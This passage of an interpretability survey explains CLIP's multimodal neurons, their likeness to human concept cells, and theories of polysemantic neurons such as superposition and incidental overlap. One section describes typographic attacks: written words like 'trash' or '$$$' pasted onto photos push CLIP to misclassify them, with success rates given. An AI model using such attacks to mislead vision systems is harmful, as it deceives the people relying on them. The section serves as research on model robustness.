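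The captions for a film still, a comic and a poster showing only a title might all contain "Spider-Man". The image network then does better in training if it produces similar lists of numbers for all three, even if their pixels have little in common. Training a network to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories doesn't reward this. Goh and colleagues thought CLIP's abstract features might result naturally from matching pictures with text. An experimental version of CLIP that learned to predict text, instead of matching it with pictures, had similar features, so the exact form of training seems to matter less.

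The researchers focused on a mid-sized model, RN50-x4, and the roughly 2,560 neurons in the last convolutional layer of its image network. This network receives only pixels, so a neuron that "responds to text" responds to a picture of written words. For comparison, they showed a neuron in InceptionV1 that detects people, which responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

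### The "Halle Berry" neuron

Goh and colleagues compared CLIP's neurons to cells in the human brain. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) describes recordings from eight people with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. In one patient, a neuron in the hippocampus responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to the letters of her name. It also responded to photographs of her dressed as Catwoman, but not to pictures of other Catwomen. Quian Quiroga told Scientific American that the neuron was responding to "the abstract concept of Halle Berry" and not to any visual feature.

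In another recording, a small group of neurons responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient thought both buildings were the Opera House. An observer who didn't know that could mistake the response for a case of mixing.

Such responses to names were rare. The electrodes picked up 993 units, of which 343 were single neurons and the rest were small groups of neurons that the researchers could not separate. Only 132 units responded to any picture, 51 responded to different pictures of the same person, building, animal or object, and eight responded to a person or thing and its written name. By contrast, Goh told Axios that most neurons in CLIP show some response across photographs, drawings and text (*Seeing like an AI*, 2021).

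The brain cells may also have represented more than one thing each. Eight of the 51 units responded to two people, or to a person and an object, and Quian Quiroga and colleagues suspected that many cells represented more than they had time to discover. A rough calculation supports this. If a patient can recognise 10,000 people and things, and each neuron responds to only one, 94 pictures would activate fewer than 1% of neurons, but about 13% of the units responded to at least one picture. The researchers had chosen some pictures after interviewing the patients and repeated those that had worked, so the real discrepancy is smaller, but it is hard to explain completely.

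CLIP's multimodal neurons most resemble the human neurons studied by Quian Quiroga and colleagues in the range of inputs they respond to. In both, a single unit responds to a photograph, a drawing and a name, so it can't be detecting a simple visual pattern. The origins may also be similar, since Quian Quiroga and colleagues thought the responses came from repeatedly seeing or hearing different pictures and words associated with the same person. *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus* (2022) found that networks trained on both images and text matched brain scans of the human hippocampus better than networks trained on one kind of input. That result concerns patterns across a whole brain region, so it is only weak evidence about single cells.

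The comparison with brain cells is weaker for how specific the neurons are. CLIP has no dedicated neuron for most of the people it can recognise. The 2005 study found a brain cell for Jennifer Aniston, but Goh and colleagues found no such neuron in CLIP, although its neuron for the television series "Friends" fires for her. CLIP's neurons also fire weakly for related people and things. Some brain cells may do the same, but the 2005 study would have missed weak responses because it counted only those at least five standard deviations above the cell's resting activity. Goh and colleagues thought that the term "concept neuron", which some neuroscientists use, would encourage people to read too much into CLIP. They preferred to think of its neurons as topic detectors.

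### Steering a picture towards a theme

The researchers studied what a neuron responds to by looking at its dataset examples, finding the English words that activated it most when rendered as images, and using activation maximization. The methods of 2016 and 2017 could separate some of a neuron's facets, but they did not let researchers choose which one to see.

Goh and colleagues developed faceted feature visualization, which steers the picture towards a theme such as faces, text, logos, buildings or nature. They first collected images of the theme and trained a simple linear classifier to tell them from ordinary images, using the activations in one of CLIP's lower layers. Then they looked for the picture x that maximizes

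f(g(x)) + Σᵢ wᵢ gᵢ(x) (∂f/∂gᵢ)

Here g(x) is the list of activations in the lower layer, f turns them into the activation of the neuron under study, and wᵢ is the classifier's weight for lower neuron i. The last factor is how much the studied neuron's activation changes when gᵢ increases slightly. The first term makes the picture excite the neuron. The second rewards patterns that both belong to the theme and contribute to the neuron's activation.

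Suppose the theme is faces and the neuron responds to crying. Tears and smiles both suggest a face, so each has a weight of 1. Each also has an activation of 2 in the current picture. Tears raise the neuron's activation at a rate of 0.5, and smiles lower it at the same rate. The second term is then 1 × 2 × 0.5 = 1 for tears and 1 × 2 × (−0.5) = −1 for smiles, so the optimization produces a crying face. Without the last factor, tears and smiles would each score 2, and the picture might show a smiling face even though smiles lower the neuron's activation. Goh and colleagues tried this simpler version and found its pictures much worse.

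The method is biased because the researchers choose the theme. A picture of a face made this way shows which kind of face strongly activates the neuron, but not that faces are an important part of what it responds to. The method also cannot reveal responses to a theme for which nobody collected images, so it is better for illustrating known responses than for discovering new ones.

### Labelling images at every activation level

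The most careful evidence came from images that the researchers labelled by hand, more than 1,500 in all. They divided a neuron's full range of activations into equal steps, from the most negative to the most positive, and sampled the same number of images from each. A person then sorted the images into categories without knowing how strongly each one had excited the neuron. For each step, the researchers estimated

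P(category | activation) = labelled images in the category / all labelled images in that step

Very strong activations are rare, so finding images for the highest activation steps required running millions of images through the network. Activations are given in standard deviations, a measure of how much the neuron's activation typically varies between images.

These plots show which categories of images produce high activations, but not how many examples of a category the neuron misses. Suppose a million images include 1,000 of one politician. If he appears in 95 of the 100 images that activate a neuron most strongly, the top of the plot shows 95%. The other 905 pictures of him could all have activations near zero, where they would be hard to notice among almost a million other images.

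### Three neurons

Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh found the Spider-Man neuron, number 244, while looking through dataset examples. It responds to people in the Spider-Man costume, comics and drawings of him, real spiders, spider-shaped icons, and the word "spider". It also responds to other heroes and villains from the films and comics. The researchers did not plot its responses by activation level, as they did for three other neurons, so the article does not show how much more strongly it fires for Spider-Man than for an ordinary spider.

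The researchers labelled about 650 images for a neuron that responds to Donald Trump. Of the images that activated it above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% had to do with him, including photographs, caricatures, effigies and hats with his slogan. Images of colleagues such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon produced weaker activations. To compare people more systematically, the researchers searched the internet for pictures of public figures speaking at a microphone, removed those without a clear view of the face, and took the median activation for each person. The ranking by median roughly matched the researchers' sense of how closely each person was associated with Trump.

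The most negative activations included pictures of Martin Luther King and rainbow flags. Only four of the labelled images belonged to this group, so the researchers tested 20 more, taking the top ten search results for "black rights" and the top ten for "gay rights". These reliably gave activations roughly three to six standard deviations below zero. The activations were measured before the ReLU step, which sets negative values to zero, so later parts of the network cannot distinguish these images from neutral ones by this neuron alone.

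The third case was one of three neurons for parts of Africa. Goh and colleagues called it the East Africa neuron, although the country name that activated it most was "Ghana", which is in West Africa. They labelled more than 400 images and found that the content changed abruptly between medium and strong activations. The strongest activations came from flags, country names, maps, local phone companies and other national signs. The medium ones, which are much more common, seemed to depend mostly on the ethnicity of the people in the picture. No other neuron they had studied closely showed such a clear change.

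The researchers suggested that a person's appearance is weak evidence of a region but is present in every picture of people, while a flag is strong evidence but rare. The strength of a clue can be expressed as

evidence = log₁₀ [ P(clue | region) / P(clue | elsewhere) ]

In an invented example, 10,000 of a million pictures come from the region. A flag appears in 1% of those and 0.001% of the rest, which gives it a score of 3. About 110 pictures contain the flag, and 91% of them come from the region. Some aspect of people's appearance occurs in 40% of the pictures from the region and 4% of the rest, which gives it a score of 1. About 43,600 pictures contain it, but only 9% of them come from the region. A neuron that added up evidence for a single region would therefore respond strongly to flags, while most of the pictures that moderately activated it would show people from elsewhere.

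This neuron's dataset examples leave out most of its responses, and a researcher who classified its responses by appearance might call it mixed. La Rosa and colleagues found that many more neurons looked mixed across their full activation range than at the top of it. Some of those neurons may have been combining strong and weak evidence for one thing. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a language model. At their strongest activations, its neurons were about as easy to interpret as the features of a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, but they were noticeably harder to interpret than those features when the examples came from the full range. In that study, however, the weaker responses formed several separate clusters, which the paper offers as a model of polysemanticity.

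### Inputs with nothing in common as pixels

Before 2021, the abstraction reading usually meant finding a visible property that the inputs shared, such as pairs of shiny discs or vertical rails. The "something underwater" neuron of 2016 was more abstract, but turtles and divers still share blue water. A photograph of a spider and the word "spider" in black letters on white share no shape, colour or texture that would set them apart from other pictures. By the standards of earlier studies, a neuron that responds to both would look like a clear case of mixing. The two inputs are related by meaning, which CLIP could learn from the captions it was trained on.

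This makes the reading harder to rule out for other neurons, and makes tests on new inputs more important. Goh and colleagues showed region neurons an unlabeled world map, and many responded to the right part of it. A neuron for positive sentiments responded to "thank you" in English, French, German and Spanish, and to the Indonesian for "congratulations". When the researchers made a picture for a South African neuron, the word "Imbewu" appeared in it. They did not know that this was the name of a South African television drama until they looked it up, so they could not have read the connection into the neuron.

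A 2022 study by Ghiasi and colleagues also found features in CLIP for death and for music whose images had no visual similarity, according to *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024). Goh told Fortune (2021) that the multimodal neurons might be evidence that networks are "not as incomprehensible as we might think".

OpenAI reported in its announcement that CLIP could often recognise photographs of San Francisco, sometimes down to the neighbourhood, but that the team had found no San Francisco neuron. They also could not explain the recognition as a combination of neurons for "California" and "city". They believed the information lay along some direction in the layer or in a more complicated form, which is the wrong-unit reading for this concept.

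Combinations of neurons were easier to find for emotions. CLIP distinguishes more emotions than it has neurons for, and the researchers worked out which neurons in the image network contribute to captions such as "I feel jealous". In their simplified account, jealousy is a success neuron plus a grumpy neuron, and boredom is a relaxed neuron plus the same grumpy neuron. The grumpy neuron contributes to several emotions but has the same meaning in each. To check such results, the researchers gave the network a blank image, raised the activation of the most important neuron, and confirmed that the caption's score increased.

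### Where association ends and mixing begins

Goh and colleagues inspected a sample of 50 neurons from CLIP's last convolutional layer. They judged 76% interpretable, 18% polysemantic with facets that made sense separately, and 6% impossible to interpret so far. In a sample this small, the 18% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so it is not clearly lower than the 31% that Mu and Andreas, using different methods, found in a scene classifier.

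Whether a neuron counts as interpretable depends on how loosely related its inputs can be and still belong to one concept. A Barack Obama neuron that also fires for Michelle Obama counts, as does a morning neuron that fires for breakfast. A neuron for waste containers that also responds to necklaces presumably does not. Under the definition in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a polysemantic neuron must respond strongly to two distinct concepts, and changing its activation must affect the network's behaviour for both. This excludes accidental responses but does not settle where to draw the line, because Barack and Michelle Obama are also distinct concepts.

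The Trump neuron suggests one way to distinguish neurons that represent a topic from mixed neurons. If a neuron represents a topic, its activation should decline gradually as inputs become less closely associated with that topic. Goh and colleagues described person neurons as landscapes in which the person is only the tallest peak. A mixed neuron should have two peaks with nothing related in between.

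Another approach is to compare activations across the rest of the layer. Two things that the network associates should produce similar activations in many neurons, while two that merely share a neuron should produce different activations in the others. Goh and colleagues made such a comparison for a neuron that responds to words such as "terrorism" and "attack" but also to "Islam" and "Muslim". They recorded the activations of the whole layer for pictures of single words, subtracted the average over 10,000 words, and measured the cosine between the results. "Muslims" scored 0.52 with "terrorist", higher than any other word that did not contain "terror". The link was therefore not limited to one neuron, and the researchers counted it among the biases in CLIP's representations. By this test it is an association, which shows that the abstraction reading can apply to any idea that is common in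 the training data, even if it is false or unfair.

Some neurons, which Goh and colleagues called "conjoined", fall between association and mixing. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, another to Christmas and the word "ass", and a third to actors and velociraptors. The concepts are unrelated in meaning but similar in spelling, and each also has facets of its own, such as pictures of Christmas decorations. Spelling is a plausible link because some CLIP neurons respond to a string of letters according to how many letters must be added, deleted or replaced to turn it into a particular string. Turning "actor" into "raptor" takes two such changes.

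The researchers offered three possible causes. The network might have been unable to tell the words apart early in training and kept the connection afterwards. It might still confuse them under some conditions, such as very large print. Or the overlap might make it more efficient to pack many concepts into few neurons. They had not ruled out coincidence, since each concept has many facets that could happen to resemble something. One could test for coincidence by measuring whether the concepts in mixed neurons are closer in spelling than random pairs.

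The Spider-Man neuron is a borderline case. The superhero and the animal have little in common except the name and an emblem, much like Philip and the Philippines. But Spider-Man's costume, powers and stories all refer to spiders, so the two also appear together in pictures and captions. An angel neuron that responds to "Los Angeles", and to California on a map, is harder to classify, because the city's name means "the angels" but little else connects the city to angels.

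### Written words that change the classification

If CLIP's neurons respond the same way to a word and the thing it names, adding the word to a picture should change how the network classifies it. Goh and colleagues called this a typographic attack. When they wrote "pizza" eight times across a photograph of a chihuahua, the network's score for pizza rose to 83.7%.

To measure how often this works, they added text to 1,000 ImageNet validation images, in the same font and at the same eight positions. They counted an attack as a success if the target category became the most likely one and CLIP had not already put the image in that category. Without the text, CLIP with a simple classifier on top got 74.2% of the images right.

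| Text added | Target category | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | Great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | Piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The best attack reached 97%. The researchers found some of the words, including "shark" and "pizza", by trying short category names. They found "trash", "meow" and "$$$" by looking for neurons that responded to both the object and some text. The second group is more informative because the researchers could use the neurons' responses to predict errors that the category names would not have suggested. For example, neuron 1330 responds to piggy banks and to "$$$", and OpenAI used the dollar signs to make the network classify a dog as a piggy bank.

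The attacks show that CLIP's response to text is not noise, because it affects the model's output. They do not show how much of the effect passes through any one neuron, and neither does the igloo that Mu and Andreas pasted into an image of a corridor.

The attacks also help distinguish abstraction from compression. Under compression, later layers should separate a neuron's features again, but CLIP classifies the word "trash" and a picture of a rubbish bin in much the same way, as one would expect if they stand for the same thing. The waste container neuron's response to necklaces allows a comparison with an unrelated feature. If CLIP also classified dogs with necklaces as waste containers, later layers would be failing to separate even unrelated features, and the success of the text attacks would be weaker evidence of shared meaning.

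### Multimodal neurons in a text model

CLIP's training process directly trained its image network to connect pictures with words. By contrast, *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) studied a system that combined BEIT, an image network trained without any text, with GPT-J, a language model trained without images. A single linear layer, trained on captioned pictures, converted BEIT's output into input for GPT-J, which was not changed.

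The researchers first tested whether the linear layer already translated pictures into words. They looked up the words nearest to its output and found that these matched the pictures no better than words chosen by random inputs. The translation therefore seems to happen inside GPT-J. To find the neurons responsible, they scored each neuron for its contribution to a word in the caption:

score = z × (∂y/∂z)

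Here z is the neuron's value before its activation function and y is the model's score for the word. The result roughly estimates how much the word's score would fall without the neuron. One high-scoring neuron responded to the part of a picture that showed a horse and made words such as "horses", "racing" and "ponies" more likely.

Deleting the 6,400 highest-scoring neurons for a picture lowered the probability of the chosen caption word by 80% on average, while deleting as many random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. The 6,400 neurons are only about 1.4% of the roughly 459,000 such neurons in GPT-J, but they are far too many for the test to show what any single neuron does. The result makes it less likely that multimodal neurons depend on training with images and text together from the start, since a language model had apparently formed suitable neurons from text alone.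 *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) also describes neurons that respond to both pictures and text, usually with matching meanings, and others that respond to only one.

### Splitting CLIP's neurons into finer features

Later studies of CLIP found more mixing than the 2021 sample suggested, though in different kinds of neuron. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, studied a version of CLIP whose image network is a transformer. Many neurons in it store similar information, so deleting one tells researchers little. They instead calculated what each neuron adds to the final output by way of the later attention layers, which move information between parts of the image. For each neuron, this contribution was large for fewer than 2% of images and lay roughly along one direction r. Because CLIP places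 pictures and captions in the same space, they could approximate that direction as a sum of text directions:

r ≈ γ₁t₁ + γ₂t₂ + …

Each t is CLIP's list of numbers for a word or description, and each γ is its weight. One neuron's leading words included "motorhome", "yacht" and "cabriolet", and pictures of both cars and boats activated it. Another neuron's leading words were "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent", which could all belong to winter. The researchers concluded that each neuron corresponds to several concepts, often unrelated. However, the approximation needed 128 descriptions per neuron to come close to the network's original accuracy. Any direction that does not match a single phrase exactly will need several, so a long list does not by itself show that a neuron is mixed.

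Better evidence came from using the lists to make CLIP misclassify images. To make it classify a dog as a deer, for example, Gandelsman and colleagues looked for words that shared neurons with "deer" and had an image generator add the things they named to pictures of dogs. The attack worked on about 23% of the images, compared with 0.3% when the words came from random neurons. For ships and trucks, the figures were 5.7% and 0%. The neurons' secondary responses therefore affect the output, and later parts of the network do not always separate them from the main ones. The success rates are far below those of the best typographic attacks, which fits the idea that CLIP connects a word with its object more closely than it connects two things that share neurons.

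*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) replaced the original units with directions learned by a sparse autoencoder. It scored each unit by the similarity of the images that excite it, with more weight on those that excite it strongly. In a large CLIP model, the best original unit in each layer scored 0.01, while the best learned unit scored at least 0.57, even when the autoencoder had no more units than the layer. When people compared sets of images from two units, they judged the higher-scoring unit's set more uniform in 79% of cases.

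The contrast is probably exaggerated. The original units take both positive and negative values, and the score sets the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1, so an image with no special effect on a unit still receives considerable weight. The learned units are exactly zero for most images, so those images receive no weight. DINOv2, the network that measured similarity, learned from images without captions and would presumably rate a spider and the word "spider" as very different. A perfect multimodal neuron would then look mixed. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes a score that needs no outside network and applies it to CLIP, among others. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) sorts CLIP's learned features by how much they depend on the context in an image, a property separate from what they mean.

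Methods that split a neuron by its inputs have a similar problem. *DUNE* groups the images that excite a neuron by which neurons in the previous layer caused the response. It then divides the incoming weights among several new units, whose pre-ReLU activations add up exactly to the original's. But facets of a single concept can also reach a neuron through different inputs, as in the dog-head circuit. A picture of a spider and the letters of its name very likely reach neuron 244 through different neurons. The method might therefore split neuron 244 into one unit for spiders and another for the word, which would each be easier to interpret but would no longer show the remarkable fact that a single neuron responded to both.

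## The superposition hypothesis of 2022 and other causes of mixed neurons

Nobody has a complete list of the features in InceptionV1 or CLIP, so nobody could check whether those networks had more features than neurons. In September 2022, Elhage and colleagues, including Olah, avoided this problem by training small networks on features they had made up. Their paper says that polysemantic neurons had prompted the superposition hypothesis, as one of the most plausible explanations for them. The small networks did compress their features, and the results showed what the hypothesis would predict about larger networks. However, neurons can also become mixed when a network has enough of them for every feature.

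### Two features in one number

The smallest case has two on/off features and one hidden number. Each x is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. The network stores the features with weights of +1 and −1 and reads them back with ReLU:

h = x₁ − x₂

first feature = ReLU(h), second feature = ReLU(−h)

| Present | h | First feature, as read | Second feature, as read | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
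| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The network recovers each feature exactly when it appears alone. When both appear, they cancel and the network misses both.

If each feature occurs independently with probability p, both occur together with probability p², so the expected error is 2p². Storing only the first feature and always treating the second as absent gives an expected error of p. At p = 0.05, the expected error is 0.005 for sharing the number and 0.05 for dropping a feature. The two are equal at p = 0.5, and above that sharing is worse. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that a network that drops a feature can lower its error to p(1 − p) if it outputs the feature's average value instead of zero. This moves the break-even point to p = 1/3.

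ReLU is essential here. According to the survey's calculations, the best linear readout would explain only half of the variation in each feature, no matter how rare the features are.

If the features are not independent, the loss from sharing depends on the probability q that they occur together. This loss is 2q, so sharing is better than dropping a feature (again read as zero) whenever q is less than p/2. Each feature must therefore be absent from more than half of the inputs that contain the other. The turtles and scuba divers of 2016 would probably meet this condition, since most photographs of turtles presumably contain no diver.

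Whether sharing is better also depends on how important each feature is. If errors on the second feature count only a tenth as much as errors on the first, the loss is 1.1p² with sharing and 0.1p if the second feature is dropped. Sharing is therefore better only if p is below 1/11.

The hidden number in this example is linear, so it can be negative. A ReLU neuron would output 0 for the second feature and lose it. The example illustrates the trade-off between storing more features and making more errors, but it does not describe a neuron that fires for two features.

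### When trained networks share neurons

Elhage and colleagues let training choose the weights. Their first networks compressed n features into m hidden numbers and tried to reconstruct them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature was absent with a fixed probability and otherwise had a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimized the squared errors, with more weight on the more important features.

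With five features and two hidden numbers, what the network stored depended on how often the features were present. When they were always present, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two opposite pairs, like the +1 and −1 above. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions then have a cosine of about 0.31, so each feature also slightly raises the readings of its neighbours. Adding a negative constant b before ReLU can remove small errors of this kind. Networks without ReLU never stored more features than they had hidden numbers.

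These hidden layers had no ReLU of their own, so the researchers had no reason to expect their units to be pure. They therefore added ReLU to the hidden layer and trained networks with ten features and five neurons. When features were present at least half the time, every neuron was pure. When they were present 20% to 50% of the time, three neurons stayed pure and the other two represented three features in a kind of binary code. At 5% to 8%, all five neurons were mixed and together represented eight features.

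These were the best of 1,000 networks trained for each setting, although the typical solutions were often similar. As Elhage and colleagues acknowledged, this design also had a weakness, because the hidden ReLU did nothing useful for the task. The network shifted its activations upwards to where ReLU had no effect whenever it could.

The next task required ReLU because the networks had to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), each feature needs two neurons of its own, so 40 neurons can handle only 20 features without sharing. All the neurons were pure when features were present 30% of the time. A few were slightly mixed at 10%, and all were highly mixed at 0.1%. At frequencies in between, some neurons were pure and others mixed, and the pure ones tended to represent the most important features.

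Many of the mixed neurons had one main feature with a large weight and one or more secondary features with smaller weights. Their strongest activations would come almost entirely from the main feature, while their weaker ones would come from a much more mixed set of features. The researchers noted that neurons in language models behave similarly. La Rosa and colleagues later found the same pattern in an image classifier.

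The absolute-value networks also show how a weak response can be useful. One arrangement involves a neuron such as

a = ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂)

The next layer multiplies a by ½ to estimate |x₁| and by 2 to estimate |x₂|. If x₂ is −1 and x₁ is 0, the activation is ½, so the estimate of |x₂| is correct at 1 and the estimate of |x₁| is only ¼ too high. If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, the activation is 2, so the estimate of |x₁| is correct but the estimate of |x₂| is 4 instead of 0. Another neuron corrects this error by strongly lowering the estimate of |x₂| whenever x₁ is positive. Someone who saw activations of 2 and ½ might dismiss the weaker one as noise, although the network relies on it.

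### How well the predictions fit real networks

If real networks behave like the toy ones, their neurons should become more mixed as features become rarer. Elhage and colleagues used this to explain why InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, which detect features such as floppy ears that are rarer than the edges detected earlier. They also reported that neurons in the first neuron layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic. That layer may partly serve to tell apart different meanings of the same text, such as "die" in English, German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and each of those cases is rare.

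Both observations fit the hypothesis, but researchers had made them before the toy networks existed, so they support it less than a successful new prediction would. The trend in InceptionV1 could also have causes other than rarity. Later layers combine more of the network's earlier results, so there are more points at which other causes could produce mixing.

Elhage and colleagues made one new prediction, that mixture-of-experts models would have less superposition. These models run only some of their neurons for each input, so they can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports finding no direct test of this prediction. The closest experiment it describes is by Kong and colleagues (2026), who split neurons into several smaller ones without increasing the number of non-zero weights. On logic tasks, this lowered the networks'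 polysemanticity scores and raised their accuracy, with the largest gains where many features had shared each neuron. This is consistent with the idea that neurons are mixed because networks compress many features into fewer neurons. But splitting the neurons at random worked almost as well, so the gains do not depend on identifying which features a neuron combines.

Researchers outside the team soon replicated the basic toy-model results. A group at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, also found that the point where sharing begins depends heavily on the activation function.

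In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis and colleagues (2022) worked out the best allocation mathematically for a related toy model. They measured how much of a dimension each feature has to itself:

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

Here wᵢ is the feature's direction, and the sum includes the feature itself. In the smallest case, each feature has a capacity of 1 / (1 + 1) = ½. The total capacity cannot exceed the number of dimensions.

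In this model, fractions such as ½ can be optimal only if a feature's values have a kurtosis above 3, the value for a bell curve. Kurtosis is high when a feature is usually near its average but occasionally far from it. An on/off feature has a kurtosis above 3 when it is present in less than about 21% of inputs. The smallest case gave break-even points of 50% and 33%. All three figures support the view that rare features are more likely to share, but none can serve as a threshold for a real network.

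### Rotated features and redundancy

A layer can have mixed neurons without compression, because its features can have perpendicular directions that do not line up with its neurons, as in the wrong-unit reading. This misalignment is expected in the main channel that carries information between the layers of a transformer, where no function acts on each unit separately. Elhage and colleagues prefer not to call the units there neurons. The same misalignment could also explain some mixed neurons in image classifiers, since the rotation experiment of 2017 did not rule this out.

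In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), Bereska and Gavves also discuss the possibility that random noise during training produces mixed neurons by encouraging redundancy. A common source of noise is dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step. Suppose a layer has four neurons and four features. If each feature has its own neuron, switching one off deletes a whole feature. If the network spreads each feature evenly over all four neurons, in perpendicular directions, switching one off leaves three-quarters of every feature's signal, with some interference from the others. Every neuron is then mixed, even though the layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Bereska and Gavves present this as a hypothesis and adopt superposition as their working explanation.

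### Overlaps that begin by chance

A network's weights are random before training, so some neurons happen to respond slightly more than others to a given feature. Training can strengthen this difference until one neuron represents the feature. If the same neuron happens to start with the stronger response to both dogs and aeroplanes, it may end up representing both. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this incidental polysemanticity and show that it can occur even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

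Their preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, works through the process in a toy network much like the first ones from 2022, with a penalty on the total size of the hidden activations. Two forces act on the weights that connect one feature to the neurons. One increases each weight in proportion to its size, and the penalty reduces every weight by the same amount, λ. If s is the sum of the squares of the feature's weights, a weight w changes at a rate of

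(1 − s)w − λ

for positive w, leaving out a constant factor. Suppose s is 0.9 and λ is 0.01. A weight of 0.2 grows, because 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.01 = 0.01. A weight of 0.05 shrinks, because 0.1 × 0.05 − 0.01 = −0.005. The large weights keep growing at the expense of the small ones until only one is left.

With n features and m neurons, any two features have a 1/m chance of starting with their largest weight on the same neuron. Half of the time, the two weights have the same sign. The features then interfere, and at least one of them usually loses the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU removes the interference, as in the smallest case, and both features stay. The expected number of mixed neurons is therefore about

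n(n − 1)/2 × 1/m × 1/2 ≈ n²/4m

For 256 features, this gives 64 mixed neurons out of 256, or 4 out of 4,096. The trained networks followed the formula fairly closely.

Mixed neurons caused by compression should therefore disappear at a smaller width than those caused by chance overlaps. If compression were the only cause, a layer with 256 features would have no mixed neurons once it had 256 neurons. According to the formula, doubling the width to 512 would only halve the expected number of chance overlaps, from 64 to 32, and the layer would need about 65,000 neurons before even one overlap became unlikely. A real network that became less mixed as it became wider would fit both explanations, so researchers would need to know how many features it had to tell them apart.

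Chance overlaps were unusually likely to persist in the toy network because its training data contained only one feature at a time, so two features on the same neuron never cancelled each other. If they had often appeared together, training would have tended to separate them. The penalty on activations is also uncommon in practice, although Lecomte and colleagues later found that random noise in the neurons can have the same effect. This version of the theory also fits the car circuit of 2020 poorly, because the penalty favours one neuron per feature and that circuit spread the car feature over several dog neurons.

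*Incidental polysemanticity* suggests an experiment for neurons that mix features by chance. Researchers could copy a mixed neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies so that the network's output stays the same, add a little noise to the incoming weights, and continue training. Each copy might then take over one of the features. The paper does not say that anyone has tried this. It also leaves open whether researchers could recognize a chance overlap from the trained network alone, and whether most mixing in real networks arises by chance.

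### Meanings that depend on strength

All the explanations so far assume that a feature corresponds to a direction. A network could also use different strengths of the same activation for different features. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 for cats and 3 for cars. Later layers can compute

car = ReLU(a − 2)

cat = ReLU(a − 3 × car)

An activation of a = 1 decodes to a cat and no car, and a = 3 to a car and no cat. Both features lie along the same direction in the layer, so no other direction would help to separate them. A faint car with an activation of 2 would register as a strong cat, and the code takes two steps to read. Elhage and colleagues accept that such codes are possible but suspect that they are generally inefficient for networks. A code like this could save neurons, but a network could also use it when it has neurons to spare.

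Black and colleagues proposed describing a network by the regions into which its neurons divide the space of inputs. Each ReLU neuron divides the space of possible inputs to its layer into two parts, one where it is on and one where it is off. Two neurons can divide the space into four regions, and more neurons can divide it into many more. Within one region, called a polytope, each neuron stays on or stays off, so the network only multiplies and adds. A direction can then have different meanings in different regions. This might apply to neuron 233 in a late layer of InceptionV1, which seems to respond to dog noses and metal poles.

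The researchers tested whether the strength of activations matters as well as their direction. They multiplied all the activations in one layer of InceptionV1 by the same number, which changes their strength but not their direction. The network then labelled a photograph of a cougar "cheetah". They also report that, in image classifiers and language models, groups of neighbouring regions can have a single meaning where directions have several unrelated ones.

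The cougar result is weak evidence that features depend on activation strength. Any network with ReLU and constant terms can change its answer when its activations are scaled up, even if it stores every feature as a direction. The new answer was still a big cat, and Black and colleagues took such related answers as a reason to keep the idea of directions in a modified form. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites other evidence from language models, in which some quantities follow curves through the space of activations and some concepts take up several dimensions, but adds that nobody knows how common these cases are.

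### Concepts that people do not recognize

A neuron may also look mixed because the observer lacks the concept it represents. A neuron that tracked entropy, a physical measure of disorder, would activate more strongly when a gas became hotter and also when two different gases mixed. Someone who had never studied thermodynamics might see two unrelated responses. Elhage and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and might use a chemical structure that nobody understands yet.

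Researchers cannot test this explanation in toy networks, because they choose the features themselves and so always know what they are. The evidence comes from cases in real networks where someone eventually found the common property, such as the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1. In language models, the property can be as simple as a shared word. Ait Hou and Hwa point out that earlier studies of compression and chance overlaps had not checked for this. Such cases show that researchers do sometimes mistake a neuron with one common property for a mixed one, but finding such a property for one neuron is little evidence that another neuron has one.

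### What nobody has measured

Researchers have shown, mostly in small networks or by mathematical argument, that several causes can produce mixed neurons. These results don't establish how much each cause contributes in a large trained network. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, published in September 2026, considers compression, rotation, and redundancy from training noise, and states that their relative contributions in trained models "have not been measured".

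To establish that a real layer compresses features, researchers would have to show that it has more features than neurons and that a single method of reading its activations can recover them. Researchers can set a sparse autoencoder to produce any number of directions, so the number it produces is not evidence of how many features the network has.
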